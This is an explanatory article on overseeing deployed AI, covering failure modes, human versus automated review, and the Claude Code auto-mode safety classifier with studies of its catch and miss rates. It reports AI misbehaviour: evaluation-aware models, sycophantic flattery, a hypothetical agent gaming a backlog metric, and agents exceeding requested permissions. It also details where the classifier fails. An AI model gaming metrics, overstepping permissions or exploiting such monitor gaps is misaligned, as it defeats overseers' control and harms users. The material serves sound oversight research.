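# Human and automated oversight of deployed AI models, and the difficulty of explaining models to their operators

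## What overseeing a deployed model involves

An AI model is deployed once people rely on it for real work, such as reading medical scans, driving taxis or sorting job applications. Overseeing it means noticing when it goes wrong, judging how much the error matters, stopping the harm and repairing the cause. People or other software can do this work, and many organisations use both. Laws and official guidance often call for human involvement, on the assumption that a person will catch what the software misses. The evidence for that assumption is mixed so far.

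### What changes when testing ends

Before release, the organisation that builds a model tests it on a finite set of cases that somebody chose. After release, the inputs come from people who have never seen those cases and have their own purposes. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work.

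Deployed models also change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, and each made earlier test results a little less informative.

A good test result may not carry over to live use for other reasons too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so one pass does not guarantee the next. It also notes that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests and in use. Testers normally have an answer key, but in live use the right answer often arrives late, costs a lot to establish, or never arrives.

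A hypothetical national benefits agency buys a model from a software company and uses it to screen 50,000 claims a day for possible fraud. The model gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and the agency's system flags every claim that scores above 80. On an ordinary day, it flags about 1,000 claims, or 2 per cent. The agency may suspend payment on a flagged claim while it investigates. The other 49,000 claims go through without anyone looking at them.

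The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that builds a model or system and supplies it. The agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Its reviewers are *operators*, people with some power to intervene whose job is to watch a deployed model or check its outputs. The claimants are the *affected persons*. They have no control over the model, and they lose money when it wrongly flags them.

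### Ways a deployed model fails

*Drift* is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that can make the model less accurate. Suppose the agency's model learned from old cases that a claimant with five small employers in one year has often invented some of them. Then delivery and cleaning apps spread, and thousands of honest people have five small employers. The model has not changed, but it gradually flags more honest claims, with no clear point at which it began to fail.

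An unusual input can cause harm within hours. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city, where the company Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, reported that these requests go to remote human operators. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not planned for thousands of dark signals at once.

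Providers can introduce faults when they update a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the test results and user trial.

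A deployed model can seem to malfunction because of a fault in the software around it. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to clear the model's older reasoning from any session left idle for over an hour. Willison (2026) relays the company's account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff had not encountered the problem themselves partly because they were using different builds of the software from the public's.

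In a case of misuse, a person uses the model for a harmful purpose, though the model may work exactly as its provider built it to. A participant in one of the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues gave the example of people who take a released model, train it further and use it to generate child sexual abuse material. The participant said that many organisations do not monitor for this.

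The last type of failure involves AI agents. An *agent* is a system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by itself and can act on other software, for example by editing files, sending messages or changing records. If the benefits agency told an agent to reduce the backlog of flagged claims, the agent might mark the 400 oldest as resolved without opening them. Each edit would fall within its permissions, and the backlog figure would look better than it had for months. A wrong score does harm only once a person or another program acts on it, but here the agent has already changed the records.

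### Four jobs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then watch the effect. It counts retraining the model as one kind of intervention. It helps to treat repairs like this separately, because different people usually do them and they take far longer. Oversight then consists of four jobs: noticing, judging, intervening and repairing.

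After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI went through all of them within days. It watched early use and user feedback over a weekend (noticing) and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour fell short of what it wanted (judging). That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a *rollback*, a return to the earlier version (intervening). It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process (repairing).

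OpenAI could do all this itself because it built the model and ran the service. In the benefits example, four parties share the work.

| Job | Provider (software company) | Deployer (agency) | Operator (reviewer) | Affected person (claimant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Compares results across customers, if they share them | Tracks flag rates, complaints and appeals | Sees that a particular flag looks wrong | Knows that an honest claim has gone unpaid |
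| Judging | Works out whether the fault lies in the model | Decides how many wrongful suspensions are too many | Decides whether this claim looks fraudulent | Supplies facts missing from the file |
| Intervening | Withdraws a version or rolls it back | Raises the flagging threshold or switches the model off | Cancels a suspension or passes the claim to a senior colleague | Appeals, but cannot stop the model |
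| Repairing | Retrains the model or corrects its software | Fixes data and procedures, repays claimants | Records the error so that others can trace it | Reports whether the correction worked |

Much of oversight consists of getting information from the people who have it to the people who can act on it. The claimant knows best whether the claim is honest but can do the least about the model. The company can retrain the model but may not know how it performs at the agency. Rao and colleagues report from earlier research that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information back.

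*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends appeals, feedback forms and anonymous reporting because the people affected by automated decisions notice things that developers and auditors often cannot see. An automated process can also pass a case to a person, which is called *escalation*. A *monitor* is a program that measures a deployed model's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alert, for instance when the daily number of flags jumps from 1,000 to 3,000.

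The columns describe roles, and one person can fill several. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes on particular patients and reports the pattern of mistakes to the people who maintain it. They distinguish between overseeing single outputs as they appear, overseeing the system's behaviour over weeks, and checking that the organisation is meeting its legal and contractual duties. A reviewer at the agency who sees forty claims a day could correct every bad flag among them and still have no way of knowing that flags have doubled in one region.

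### When a person acts

When a person acts, and whether the model's output has taken effect by then, matter more than where the person stands in relation to a "loop". The common names for oversight arrangements describe the person's place in the loop, so they are not much help.

*Human-in-the-loop* means that an output or action takes effect only after a person approves it. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate, which stays shut until someone opens it, and the second to a switch, which someone must throw to stop the process. A system that waits for approval may look nearly the same to the person at the screen as one that allows thirty seconds to object. But if that person doesn't respond, the first system does nothing and the second goes ahead.

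In on-the-loop arrangements, the person may be able to stop an output before it takes effect, or may only review it afterwards, which mainly improves later decisions. In *automated oversight*, or automation-in-the-loop, software, often another model, checks the deployed model and blocks, corrects or stops it without waiting for a person. People take part beforehand, by setting the limits the software enforces, or afterwards, by reading its records.

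Writers use these labels loosely. Baum and Laux complain that "human-in-the-loop" is applied both to a worker who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They reserve "human oversight" for the on-the-loop position, because a person who must approve every output is part of the process and therefore badly placed to supervise it. The EDPS paper doesn't make this distinction, and counts approving and rejecting outputs among an operator's normal tasks. Statutes have their own definitions. Anyone who meets one of these labels in a contract or product brochure can find out what it means by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

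In one flagged claim, a woman with two part-time jobs correctly declares £900 of income for March. The tax record shows £1,400 because one employer entered her February wages late. The model scores her claim at 87.

With a human in the loop, the system proposes a suspension and her payments continue until a reviewer confirms it. The reviewer opens the payslips, sees the February date and rejects the flag, and she never hears about it. At ten minutes a claim, reviewing 1,000 flags a day takes about 167 hours of work, or 24 reviewers working seven hours each. It also matters which action needs approval. If the agency instead held back every flagged payment until a reviewer approved it, a long queue would stop her money just as a suspension would, much as Waymo's cars sat waiting for replies.

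With a human on the loop, the system might schedule the suspension for six in the evening and list it on a reviewer's screen. The suspension goes through unless a reviewer cancels it in time. Or the system might suspend payment at once and leave staff to check a sample of suspensions the following week. The claimant then misses a payment, and gets it back quickly only if her claim is in the sample. The EDPS paper objects that sampling takes place after the harm and that errors in cases outside the sample may go unnoticed.

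Under automated oversight, a second program compares the dates on the payslips with those in the tax record, finds the late entry and cancels the suspension within seconds. If nobody wrote a check for late entries, the suspension takes effect just as quickly and stands until she appeals.

A real agency would probably mix these. Software could clear the mismatches it can account for, reviewers could approve the remaining suspensions, and a small team could sample the 49,000 unflagged claims for fraud the model missed, which checks on flagged claims would not find. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person may have adjusted the braking settings beforehand. Waymo's taxis mostly drive themselves and occasionally ask for confirmation.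 After the power cut, Waymo said it would give the cars more information about outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, which presumably means asking people less often.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, the reviewer might confirm the suspension because the score is 87, even with the February payslip open. An *explanation* is an account of why a model produced a particular output, such as a line on the screen that reads "declared income is lower than recorded income". An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what determined the output. If the model had scored the claimant at 87 mainly because she has two employers, that line would be an unfaithful explanation of the score, even though it is true of her claim.

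## Choosing between people and automated checks

A reviewer who opens the payslips and a program that compares the dates can both help the claimant whose employer entered her February wages late. The program costs almost nothing to run, so an agency needs a reason to prefer the reviewer. Supporters of human oversight usually give one of four: a person can notice failures that no monitor measures, can weigh context and values, does not share the model's blind spots, and can hold authority and answer for the decision. Each reason has some merit, but they depend on conditions that deployers often fail to provide. In studies of people and models working together, the pair has on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

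### Failures that no monitor measures

An automated monitor measures only what its designers thought to measure. Suppose the agency's monitor counts flags per day, and the model starts to flag people who have recently changed their surname. If the daily total stays near 1,000, the monitor raises no alert. But a reviewer who gets the cases of four newly married women in one morning may well wonder why they were flagged.

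OpenAI's expert testers had similar doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway. Human reviewers' doubts help only if the organisation is willing to halt a release or other action because of them.

The EDPS recounts that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, and that its providers had counted on oncologists to catch the mistakes. Many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* described this problem in 1983. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Operators cannot follow the machine's working in real time, so they can only judge whether its results look acceptable. If she is right, people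 should be fairly good at catching failures that produce strange results but poor at catching those that produce plausible ones.

This is a good argument for using people to discover new kinds of failure, but a much weaker one for having them check for known failures permanently, because an engineer can often automate those checks.

### Context and values

Some judgements need facts the model has no record of, such as a recent bereavement. Others need a view about which of two mistakes is worse. Supporters of human oversight expect people to supply both, and in particular to reject discriminatory recommendations.

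The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals do refuse. It ran the experiment in 2023 and published the full report in January 2025. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also played a game in which they could return or keep money that a lender had advanced, which stood in for repaying a loan.

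The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out, and accuracy fell from about 91 to about 85 per cent.

Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades how the model treated gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

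The professionals followed the discriminatory, generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared among those who used the fair model, while those who used the generic model tended to favour men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when a model graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, though, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model, and those who had a model's help earned no more than those who worked alone. Those who used the generic model still took on some of its discrimination.

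The experiment is a fair test of whether people apply values, but it tests their use of context poorly because the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and had little chance to learn anything the model had missed. In follow-up interviews, participants said their strength was assessing a person's particular situation, which the experiment could not show. Their pay also depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, so fairness could cost them money.

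An employer's incentives often have the same effect. The interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many staff processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

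The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of the experiment, concludes that individual oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. It recommends written guidance on overriding the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. Preparation may also help a little. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants began with a test designed to detect subconscious bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

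An organisation therefore has to decide what it counts as fair before its reviewers start work. It also needs software to check whether outcomes meet that standard, because discrimination usually shows up in totals that no single reviewer sees.

### Blind spots

With one checker, the share of cases in which an error gets through is the share the model gets wrong multiplied by the share of those errors the checker misses. A second checker adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first.

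Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. An independent checker that misses 10 per cent of errors lets 20 through. Now suppose the checker is a second model that learned from similar data and shares some of the first one's weaknesses. If it therefore misses 60 per cent of the errors, it lets 120 through, six times as many.

The second model may still have done well in its own tests. Suppose 111 of the first model's 200 errors come from a weakness that both models share completely, and the second model catches 90 per cent of the other 89. It then misses all 111 shared errors and about 9 others, or about 120 in total. A test on unrelated errors would have shown a miss rate of only 10 per cent.

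A person doesn't have to be very accurate to catch more errors than the second model, which lets 120 through. Someone who misses 30 per cent of errors, three times the second model's miss rate in ordinary tests, lets 60 through. If the agency has that person check what the second model passes, and they still miss 30 per cent of the remaining errors, only 36 get through.

All of these figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. A deployer would have to measure how far its own checker's errors overlap with its model's, which is hard to do with another model. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for, read and summarise research papers, and a second agent from a different model family to audit random samples of the work. The auditor agreed closely with the original agents, but the authors warn that models from different families may still make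 similar errors, so the agreement does not prove that either was right.

The case for people also assumes that they judge independently, and they may not if they see the model's output first. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms while seeing an AI system's suggested ratings. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In the example above, if seeing the model's answer first raised the person's miss rate from 30 to 60 per cent, the person would do no better than the second model.

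Baum and Laux argue that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form their own judgement or rely on the system to form it. Two reviewers can have the same screen and the same power to cancel a suspension, but one may be giving a second opinion while the other follows the system's judgement.

The obvious remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing them the model's, as some radiology departments encourage. This takes longer because the person has to work through each case from the start, and saving that time was often the reason for buying the model. Similarly, when two people review a claim, the agency gets two separate readings only if neither sees the other's conclusion. Otherwise, the second reviewer is reviewing the first one's conclusion.

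Recording judgements in this order also helps to interpret agreement figures. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have agreed with a good tool, or they may have stopped thinking about its recommendations. We cannot tell which from this figure, but we could if the officers had written down their own assessments first.

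### Authority and blame

A program cannot be held accountable by dismissal or by questioning at a tribunal. A claimant whose payments stop can reasonably ask who decided, and "the software" is an inadequate answer. Putting a person in charge of the decision seems to provide someone accountable, though that person may be blamed for something they could not have prevented.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had limited control over the system's behaviour. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, a site about ethnography.

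From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were officially allowed to override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser was still formally responsible for the category if a job seeker complained that it was wrong.

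Blame is harder to assign for the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber self-driving car hit her while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The driver had the means to intervene, so she seems to deserve some of the blame. But US accident investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she was supervising the car. Asking only why she failed to brake would have left the same design in place for other drivers.

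Four conditions, which the EDPS takes from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues, can be used to test whether an operator has real authority. The operator needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. A reviewer at the benefits agency might have a cancel button but be unable to open the payslips, and her manager might count every override as a mistake. She would have a way to intervene and perhaps the right intentions, but she would lack the information and the freedom to override. Gaube and colleagues say arrangements like hers, which give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, create an illusion of human control.

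Accountability also doesn't require a person to sign off on every case. The head of the agency can answer for a decision to let software clear late wage entries, so long as the agency records who set the rule and claimants have a way to appeal. The authority argument supports having a named person with real power over the system, who need not be one of the reviewers.

### Speed, volume and steady attention

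Automated checks have a very large advantage over human review when there are many cases or very little time. If each review takes ten minutes, the agency would need about 1,190 people working seven hours a day to review all 50,000 daily claims, but only 24 to review the flagged ones. When a car has to brake in an emergency, there is too little time for human review, however many reviewers are available.

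*AutoAnalysis* shows the same gap in research work. Vaccaro and colleagues used software to screen 15,495 records and checked 30 papers themselves at each step. They call this a sanity check, which seems right.

The other advantage of automated checks is consistency. The EDPS notes that people watching a system that rarely fails become less vigilant over time, so an operator may be least alert when the model is most reliable. A program applies the same test to the last claim on Friday as to the first on Monday. But it also misses the same problems every time, whereas even a tired reviewer would probably catch a few late wage entries and might mention them to someone.

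None of this shows whether people or programs catch more errors on a particular job. Finding out requires testing both on the same cases, as Anthropic did when it compared human testers with a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories).

### People and models working together

Many deployers avoid choosing by giving staff a model's recommendation and letting them make the final decision, hoping to combine the strengths of both. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) checked how often this works by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together.

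To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better on average by half a standard deviation.

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). On the measures that the experimenters chose, using only the stronger one would have been better on average.

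The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* of 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* of −0.54). One set of experiments makes this concrete, because the researchers used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
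| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

On the hotel reviews, people who overrode the AI introduced more errors than they corrected, for a net loss of four correct answers in every hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, which fits both rows of the table.

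Organisations often automate a decision because the model outperforms their staff, but giving staff the final say in that situation tended to make results worse.

Most studies in the 2024 analysis predate today's generative models, but newer findings are similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* of 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* of −0.35). The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. Software did nearly all the reading, with only small human audits, and the authors acknowledge that it may have made mistakes.

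How people and AI share the work seems to matter. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Both findings are correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, they suggest giving a reviewer the payslips that the program cannot read rather than asking her to redo all of its work.

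These averages should not be taken as a verdict on oversight. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. That resembles a human-in-the-loop arrangement, so the averages are weak evidence about someone who monitors a system and rarely intervenes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. The meta-analyses measure the last of these, which is the most demanding. An average score also counts all errors equally. A reviewer who wrongly cancels ten justified suspensions but stops one that would have left a family without rent money lowers the agency's accuracy, but the agency might still want her there.

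### Four questions for choosing

The arguments so far suggest asking four questions about each action that the system can take.

1. **Can the agency undo it, and would undoing it repair the harm?** If so, the system can act first and someone can check afterwards. If not, the check has to come before the action takes effect.
2. **How much time is there?** Compare the time before harm occurs with the time a person needs to look properly, including the time the case waits in a queue. If a person cannot manage it, software has to make the check, within limits that people have set beforehand.
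3. **How many cases are there?** Multiply the cases by the minutes each one takes. If the total exceeds the staff available, software should do the first pass and people should take a share they can handle.
4. **Can anyone find out which outputs were wrong?** If so, test a person and a program on the same errors, and use whichever catches more without blocking too much that is right. If not, nobody can show that an automated check works. People may still be the better choice because they can weigh reasons, but nobody can show that they work either, so appeals and separate second opinions become more important.

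Sometimes an action is irreversible, too fast for a person to review, and impossible to check reliably with software. Adding a reviewer who has three seconds to object would mainly create someone to blame, so the organisation should instead slow the action down, narrow what the system may do, or keep the system away from the action.

### From design to withdrawal

The answers change over a model's life. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, a review of guidance for health care and software that has not been through peer review, find that current frameworks call for human involvement from design through to decommissioning. That leaves open what the people should do at each stage. For the benefits agency, the four questions lead to something like this:

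| Stage | Decision | Software's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What may the model do, and which errors are worst? | Enforces the limits once people set them | Decide, after hearing from claimants and reviewers |
| Release | Is it good enough to use? | Scores it on thousands of old claims | Try unusual cases, with the power to block release |
| Operation | Should this payment stop? | Clears mismatches it can explain | Approve the other suspensions, judging before they see the score |
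| Update | Is the new version better? | Runs both versions on the same claims | Examine the claims on which the versions differ |
| Withdrawal | Should the model stop? | Pauses new suspensions at a preset limit | Decide whether to restart or retire it |

People's values are most useful in design decisions, which are few and made slowly. No test can establish whether suspending an honest claimant is worse than paying a dishonest one, and the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that leaving that question to individual reviewers later is risky.

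At release, the agency can make its mistakes easier to undo. It could start with 1,000 claims a day and let the model recommend suspensions without carrying them out. Software can measure accuracy on old claims with known outcomes, and people can look for problems that do not appear in those claims. The testers need the authority to delay the release over a concern they cannot yet quantify.

The agency can repay a claimant whose payments it wrongly suspended, but repayment a month later does not undo an eviction. This justifies having a person approve each suspension, which is possible because there are hours in which to check and 24 reviewers can handle the flagged claims. A mistaken reminder letter causes a little annoyance and the agency can correct it with another, so software can send reminders and staff can check a sample.

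An update affects every claim at once, but comparing the old and new versions reduces the number that people need to review. If the versions disagree on 1 per cent of a day's 50,000 claims, reviewers have 500 to examine, which would take 12 people about a day. The comparison will not reveal errors that both versions make, and there may be many of these because one version is usually a modified copy of the other. The agency should therefore also have people check a random sample of the claims on which the versions agree.

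When something goes badly wrong, software can pause new suspensions within seconds, and a mistaken pause only delays some investigations. Restarting puts claimants at risk again, so a person should decide whether to do it. This rule assumes that stopping is the safer option, which isn't always true, as when Waymo's taxis added to traffic jams in San Francisco by waiting. If the agency permanently retires the model, it will need people who can screen claims without it, but its reviewers may be out of practice after several years of checking the model's flags.

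## Human approval compared with automated review in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that does programming work. To fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands in a shell, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. Some shell commands are harmless, such as running a test, but others can delete a year's work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore asked by default for approval before every file change and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

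When a coding agent asks its user to approve a command, software can review the same command at the same point, which allows an unusually direct comparison between the two. In Anthropic's 2026 comparison, the software caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. However, the people were working in poor conditions, and independent researchers have since found dangers that the software mostly misses.

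A long task can produce hundreds of approval prompts, nearly all for harmless commands. This can cause *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying close attention to what one is approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of prompts. Many users also avoid prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to pre-approve some shell commands, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

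If 97 per cent of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve about that many, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. Testing whether people read the approval prompts requires planting a dangerous command among them and recording whether they reject it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans that August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow, so the design will soon affect many non-programmers.

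Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check. The edits are allowed because the user can review and reverse them later. Almost everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, which is also a language model. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again with longer reasoning before deciding.

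The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that it cannot sway the classifier's decision. Anthropic also removes the contents of any files and web pages the agent has opened, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without this material, the classifier cannot determine whether an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up.

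In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because it didn't match the request. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if no user is present.

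### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

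The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

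In this test, requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 per cent), six more than the classifier alone (89.0 per cent). The user would have had to answer a prompt for every action the classifier let through.

People added so little partly because they did especially badly on the 116 commands the classifier missed. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands it blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, not six. The commands that got past the classifier presumably looked less alarming to people too. A more attentive reviewer could still have helped, since catching half of the 116 would have raised the combined rate to about 94 per cent.

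Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers were already approving about 83 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions. They may not have read or understood the commands. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

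That last possibility is a serious weakness in the study, because people might take more care with their own projects. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Independent evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions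 of their own habits, so it cannot show how many dangerous commands they let through.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping. The post gives totals but does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they were to spot.

### False alarms and harder cases

The August results mean little without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic gives no such rate for either side of that test, but the March engineering post includes one for auto mode. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the full process blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions, or roughly 40. The quick first decision alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent.

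There is no matching figure for people, but users refuse only 3 per cent of prompts, so they cannot be wrongly refusing much more than 3 per cent of harmless commands. The classifier also seems to raise few false alarms, at least in the ordinary work of Anthropic's staff.

The second check removes most false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick decision missed 6.6 per cent of them, and the full process, which includes the second check, missed 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

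In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do it. The classifier has to decide whether "tidy up" covers that, and the user's messages may not make this clear.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. The researchers checked 253 actions that the agent took in response. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not review. Of the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones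 and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested an early version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information about the project it is protecting. But vague requests are common in real work, and the gap between false-alarm rates of 0.4 and 31.9 per cent shows how much the results depend on the mix of tasks.

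Sometimes a command doesn't contain enough information for anyone to judge whether it is safe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which programmers commonly use to delete temporary files. A file in the project defines what the command does, so it could delete the source code instead. The researchers built 102 tasks with a harmful action hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Under auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports what changed, 6.9 per cent did. The new system blocked only 2 per cent of matching harmless tasks.

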